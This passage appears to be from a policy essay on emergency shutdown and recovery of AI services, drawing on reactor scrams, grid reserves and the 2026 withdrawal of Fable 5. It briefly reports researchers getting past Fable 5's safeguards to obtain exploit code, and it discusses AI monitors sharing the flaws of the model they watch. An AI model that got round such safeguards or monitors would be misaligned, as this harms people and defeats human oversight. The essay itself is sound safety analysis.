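Other proposals also give recovery less attention than prevention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) discusses China's four-phase approach to emergencies (prevention, warning, response and recovery). The paper's own suggestions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and planning safeguards in advance, concern the first two phases.

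### Bringing the service back in stages

Anthropic's models came back in steps. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates the first step to June 26, when the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected organizations. About 100 organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure got access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

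That sequence began with the users the government trusted most. A company also has to plan for the load when it restarts. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 requests a second, can handle 1,250, and has been off for an hour. If customers resend half of the requests they missed, the service has 1.8 million extra requests to handle. With spare capacity of 250 a second, clearing them takes two hours even if they arrive at a steady rate. If they all arrive at once, the service can fail again, much as restarting programs overloaded Google's database in June 2025.

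The gateway can prevent this by admitting, say, 10 percent of accounts, then 25, 50 and 100 percent, raising the share only when response times are normal. It should select accounts rather than individual requests, because if it admitted a random half of all requests, an agent that needed ten replies in a row would get them all only about once in a thousand attempts. Customers who are still waiting should retry at random intervals, as servers do when seeking new leases.

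A small first stage of a restart tests capacity and catches obvious faults, but it is unlikely to reveal rare dangerous behavior. If one session in 100 million is dangerous, a first stage handling 1 percent of a service's 10 million daily sessions would produce a dangerous one about once in 1,000 days. A first day without incident therefore can't substitute for finding the cause.

Engineers can restore ordinary chat first, then agents that can only read data, and finally agents that can change data or spend money. They should not let interrupted agents resume automatically. The files, prices or account balances an agent was working from may have changed during the stop, and a payment it was about to make may already have gone through by another route. Each customer should check what the agent finished and restart the remaining work.

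## What has to keep running after a shutdown

After a shutdown, staff have to control any remaining danger, and another source has to supply what the stopped machine was supplying. Nuclear plants have separate cooling equipment to control the danger, and the electricity grid replaces the lost power. Hosted AI services are less well prepared to do either.

### The heat that follows a scram

Fragments of split uranium nuclei go on decaying after the control rods are in, and operators can't slow them. The fragments from a single fission give off heat at a rate that falls roughly as time to the power −1.2. Adding up the fragments from every fission during the reactor's run gives a formula usually credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. Homo Deus Lab's *Decay Heat Simulator*, a teaching page, uses this version:

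*P* / *P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

*P* is the decay heat and *P*₀ the reactor's heat output before the scram. The time since the scram is *t*, and the time the reactor had been running is *T*, both in seconds. For a reactor that ran for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, the formula gives:

| Time after the scram | Share of former heat | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 6.4% | 192 megawatts |
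| One hour | 1.1% | 32 megawatts |
| One day | 0.47% | 14 megawatts |
| One week | 0.25% | 8 megawatts |

The heat falls to about a sixth of its initial level within the first hour, then takes the rest of the day to fall by a little more than half. After a day, it could still boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour.

These figures are approximate. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, such formulas probably overestimate the heat, by a factor of two or less. Argonne also could not find the formula in the Way and Wigner papers that a handbook cites as its source. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives rounder, higher values of about 7 percent at shutdown, 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day. By any of these estimates, the fuel needs cooling for days.

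Fukushima Daiichi in Japan lost cooling after a successful scram. Three of the plant's six reactors were running when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on March 11, 2011, and all three inserted their control rods automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators started and powered the cooling equipment. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site and disabled all but one of the generators, along with most of the switchgear and many of the batteries. The generators were redundant, but most stood low enough for the same wave to reach them. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept two of the three supplied with water for a day or more, but fuel eventually melted in all three.

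### Why a reactor trip rarely causes a blackout

When a large reactor shuts down, the grid can lose 1,000 megawatts in a second or two. The remaining generators slow down as they take on the reactor's load, which lowers the frequency of the alternating current. Power plants with reserve capacity detect the drop and automatically raise their output.

Grid rules base the size of that reserve on the largest loss that operators expect from one event. In North America, NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires operators to hold a reserve at least equal to the "most severe single contingency" and to restore it after use. The British rule, *Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, bases the reserve on the largest sudden imbalance, such as the loss of one generating unit or power link. Operators in continental Europe have traditionally planned for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, according to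 ILR (2025), Luxembourg's utility regulator, though regulators have since approved a probability-based method.

This reserve is practical because each power plant is small compared with the grid. Spain's Vandellós II reactor was producing 1,089 megawatts just before the blackout of April 28, 2025. That was about 4 percent of the country's total load, which the trade site Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts.

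The reserve does not cover every combination of failures. The NERC standard exempts operators from its recovery requirement when several failures together exceed the largest single one.

#### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, Spain's reactors tripped because the grid had failed. EPRI (2025), a US electric power research institute, reports that generators totaling 2.2 gigawatts tripped in southern Spain within 20 seconds. Europe had planned for a loss of 3 gigawatts, so the size of the initial loss does not explain the collapse.

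The main problem was high voltage. Some of the plants that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it up further and led others to disconnect. The grid collapsed at 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the disconnections began. In a report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel found that gaps in voltage control had combined with oscillations, rapid drops in output and other factors to cause the collapse. Spare generating capacity does little against this kind of fault, because it replaces lost power without correcting the voltage.

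Four Spanish reactors were generating power at the time. A falling grid frequency slows the pumps that move water through the core, and all four reactors shut down automatically in response, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. Another three were already shut down for maintenance or refueling, but their fuel still needed cooling, so all seven depended on diesel generators.

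One backup generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, but another started automatically in its place, and the rules for a reactor in refueling required only two working backup generators. Outside power took between 5 and 15 hours to return. Restored lines failed again at three plants, including four times at Trillo. According to CSN, operators often had to repeat steps because the restoration procedures assumed a local outage with a working grid nearby.

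Telephones were unreliable too. The inspectors at the Almaraz plant did not regain contact with the regulator's emergency room until 9:35 that evening. A post-shutdown plan has to include other ways to communicate in case the shutdown, or its cause, disables the usual tools.

### What a stopped model leaves behind

A stopped AI model produces no significant heat, but its agents may have left behind unfinished work, credentials that still give access to other systems, and queued jobs. Suppose 10,000 agents each take five actions a minute, the pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and each action takes two seconds. About 1,700 actions would be in progress at any moment, so a shutdown could leave some payments unsent and others sent but unrecorded.

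Staff can sort these out quickly if each agent's program records an action before starting it and marks the record when the action finishes. They can then search for unmarked records to find everything that needs checking. Without these records, staff would have to compare the agents' logs with those of every bank, mail server and database the agents had used.

Credentials at first behave somewhat like decay heat. Suppose the same agents hold 30,000 of them. If 24,000 expire within an hour and 4,500 within a day, the other 1,500 have no expiry date:

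| Time after the stop | Credentials that still work |
|---|---|
| At once | 30,000 |
| One hour | 6,000 |
| One day | 1,500 |
| One year | 1,500 |

Decay heat falls on its own, but the last 1,500 credentials stay valid until someone revokes them. They may also be the most dangerous, since a single permanent administrator key can give more access than thousands of short-lived passes. Giving every agent credential an expiry date would reduce the problem before any emergency.

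Cleaning up requires several systems to keep running after the model stops:

- the service that revokes credentials
- the logs of what the agents did
- the tools for canceling queued and scheduled jobs
- the monitors that would detect a program the agents left running

These systems are the AI equivalent of a reactor's cooling pumps, and a broad stop can easily disable them. If the credential service runs in the same building as the model, opening the building's breakers stops both. The credentials would still work at outside companies, and staff could not revoke them from their usual screens. The company should keep these systems at another site, with their own power and network connections.

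Monitors need particular care because many of them are AI models. If engineers stop a model because they suspect a flaw in its training, a monitor built on the same model may have the flaw too. The engineers would then have to stop the monitor as well, while they still need to watch for programs left running. A monitor from a different model family, or ordinary security software, could take over.

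### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

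The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic removed both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The research firm Twimbit writes that the model was off by midnight, with no transition period for customers.

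Anthropic's other models kept running. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day but continued to offer Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. It was therefore possible to shut down one model without the others, but not to shut it down for only some users.

Mythos 5 came back first, for a list of approved US organizations. Admitting known organizations is much easier than checking every user's nationality. If Anthropic had already kept a list of verified customers, it might have been able to keep some of them connected on June 12, provided the government accepted the list.

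Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, after about 19 days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft regained access soon afterward. On most paid plans, subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

Fable 5 also came back somewhat changed. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and the service sent all blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Some users complained that the restored model was worse than the earlier version. Customers who had tested their software on the June version had reason to test it again.

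#### How customers coped

There is little public evidence of what broke, and nobody appears to have published a count of failed tasks or of customers who switched. Twimbit judged the immediate damage to be contained, because the model had been out for only three days and most companies had not built anything serious on it.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure suggests how many people could have used the model, but it doesn't measure how many relied on it. Withdrawing a model after a year of wide use would probably do far more harm than withdrawing a new one, because customers would have built software that depends on how it behaves and might have stopped maintaining the alternatives. The June withdrawal is good evidence that a company can remove a new model quickly, but weak evidence of how much harm removing an established one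 would do.

A smaller failure on July 16 had clearer data. A fault at the company supplying the model caused errors for people using Fable 5 in Copilot for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4 percent and a peak of about 31 percent. Other models were largely unaffected, and users could avoid the errors by switching to another model or to automatic model selection. A programmer at a screen can do this easily, but an unattended agent can switch only if someone has set it up to do so.

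The research and advisory company Gartner told customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to other Claude models. It advised them to choose a substitute for each type of work based on that work's risk, and to pause work where lower quality or different safety behavior would be unacceptable. Twimbit said that few business leaders could name every model their work depends on, which makes it hard to choose substitutes in advance.

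### Whether a fallback model would work

#### Capacity

An AI company has one advantage over a grid operator: the servers of a stopped model can run a different one, while a tripped reactor's turbine is useless until the reactor restarts. The delay depends on how fast the servers can load the new model. If 1,000 groups of servers each need a terabyte of weights from shared storage that can deliver one terabyte a second in total, loading them all takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

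The company needs enough standby capacity to cover those minutes. If copies of the fallback model are already running with room for 10 percent of the main model's traffic, the gateway can reserve that room for customers who can't wait, such as hospitals, and send the rest a message to try again later. The company has to list the priority customers beforehand, because it can't assess thousands of customers in 15 minutes.

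The fallback can reuse the servers only if they are secure and have power. If an intruder controls them, or staff have cut the power at the building's breakers, the fallback has to run on machines somewhere else.

#### Compatibility

A fallback model has to do the customer's job, not just respond to requests. Programmers tune their instructions to one model and write software that depends on the format of its replies. An older model used as a fallback may accept less text at once, fail at a long task, or call a tool with the wrong inputs. An error is often easier to handle than a plausible but worse answer, because the customer's software can detect it.

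Contracts can also prevent a customer from switching to a fallback model. GitHub noted that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required customers' data to be retained so that its safety classifiers could operate. A customer whose rules forbid such storage could use the other Claude models as fallbacks, but not Fable 5. Moving to a different company may require a new contract and privacy review, which take longer than most outages.

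Customers can find these problems by sending a small share of their ordinary requests to the fallback every day. If one request in 100 goes to it, a company that makes 100,000 requests a day gets 1,000 daily tests.

#### Shared faults

A fallback model can have the same fault as the model it replaces. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

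Moving users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 did little to remove any danger from the behavior in the report, and if that behavior was not dangerous, the report gave little reason to stop Fable 5. The government may also have feared that the same technique would unlock stronger abilities that only the new model had. Anthropic says it did not, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic did the testing jointly with the government and Amazon, which makes the result more credible.

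A fallback model is more likely to share some kinds of fault than others. A bug in the newest model's serving software probably won't affect an older model that runs on different software, but an unwanted behavior learned from training data might appear in every model trained on that data. In July, OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of research models, so another model from that family could not have served as a fallback. The company should test the fallback for the specific problem before sending it much traffic, or at least before giving it access to tools.

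#### Rival companies

A model from another company is less likely to share a fault, but that company may not have room for the extra users. Suppose three companies each serve a third of the market and run at 80 percent of capacity. If one stops and its users split evenly between the other two, each would need 120 percent of its capacity. To absorb the loss, all three would have to run at no more than 67 percent in normal times, leaving a third of their chips idle. The grid's reserve costs much less because one reactor supplies only a few percent of national demand.

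AI companies seldom publish their spare capacity, so outsiders can't say how close the real market is to this example. Several companies could also fail one after another. If the first rival becomes overloaded and refuses requests, customers' software will try the second, which then receives the users of both. The Iberian grid collapsed in a similar way, as each disconnection made the next more likely. Companies can limit this risk by capping how quickly new traffic grows and by serving their existing customers first.

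One government can also restrict several companies at once. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A customer that lost Fable 5 could still use OpenAI's older models but could not count on access to GPT-5.6. Forrester's *Total Recall* concludes that a model's availability no longer depends only on service contracts, and it discusses using other providers as a backup to US-based ones.

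### The cost of stopping

A reactor operator can shut down when in doubt because the consequences are usually tolerable. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant loses about $1.2 million in sales for each day it is off, and its customers usually notice nothing because reserve generation supplies them. If stopping an AI model would cut off hospitals, banks and millions of other users, the people in charge may wait for more evidence, and any harm the model is causing can grow while they wait.

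The comparison used for lost signals also shows how much the cost matters here. If *p* is now the chance that an alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the harm *H* that a stop would prevent is $1 billion, and the cost *C* of a needless stop is $100 million, or $10 million with a good fallback. The company may also bear only part of the harm itself, here a fifth:

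| Harm the decision-maker counts | Without a fallback | With a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| All of it ($1 billion) | Stop above 9% | Stop above 1% |
| The company's share ($200 million) | Stop above 33% | Stop above 5% |

Without a fallback, a company that considers only its own losses would keep the model running until it saw a one-in-three chance that the danger was real. With a fallback, it would stop at 5 percent, earlier than a public-spirited company without one. If there is an even chance that the fallback has the same fault, stopping prevents only half of the expected harm, and the threshold for a public-spirited company with a fallback rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

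Disruption to customers is not the only reason people hesitate to shut a system down. On June 27, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm even though no customer depended on it. Anthropic cited the number of people with access to Fable 5 when it objected to the government's order, but still complied within hours.

#### Requiring a fallback by law

Regulators could require AI companies to maintain a tested fallback, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. For each important use, the developer and its customers would agree in advance on a weaker but better understood model, or on a procedure that needs no AI. They would then adapt the instructions to the fallback, test it, and set up the gateway to switch to it.

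Suppose a bank uses a model to look for intruders in its network, and the developer receives credible evidence that copies of the model are helping the intruders. The developer would immediately switch the bank to an older model, and the bank would call in human analysts to cover what the older model misses. If the evidence suggested a wider problem, the developer would switch other customers too.

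The argument for a legal requirement is that the developer has too little reason to spend money on making shutdowns easy, because it loses revenue from a shutdown while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. H.R. 9917 mentions backups as one possible response to an incident, but it does not require companies to have a working backup beforehand. Customers can prepare their own software, but they can't reserve the developer's chips or keep an old model in service after the developer retires it.

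A fallback requirement could be expensive. Standby chips earn no revenue, and old models need security updates and staff who still understand them. A rule that covered every use would waste money on backups for tasks like homework help and party invitations, where users can wait a few hours. It would make more sense to start with work where a sudden stop could injure people or interrupt essential services, and to set the longest acceptable gap for each use. That limit might be a few seconds for a program that adjusts drug doses and an afternoon for one that schedules deliveries.

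Fallbacks may also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute for Fable 5 because it was recent. If a company stopped trusting every model it had trained in the past three years, the newest one it still trusted might be too weak for the work customers had since handed over. Hospitals and power companies would then need people who could still do that work and who practiced it regularly.

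Making shutdowns less disruptive could lead to too many of them. If each needless stop causes a tenth of the disruption but such stops happen 20 times as often, the total disruption from false alarms doubles. This would still be worthwhile if the additional stops prevented enough harm, but a company that stopped its model every week would soon lose the customers who need steady service. Companies with a fallback should therefore record every stop and its cause, so that staff can correct alarms that go off too easily.

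A gradual launch provides a much cheaper reserve. For the first few months after a release, most customers still have software that works with the previous model, as they did in June. The developer can keep that model running at substantial capacity until the new one has a longer record. If it has to withdraw the new model during that period, the old one will still be handling much of the traffic.
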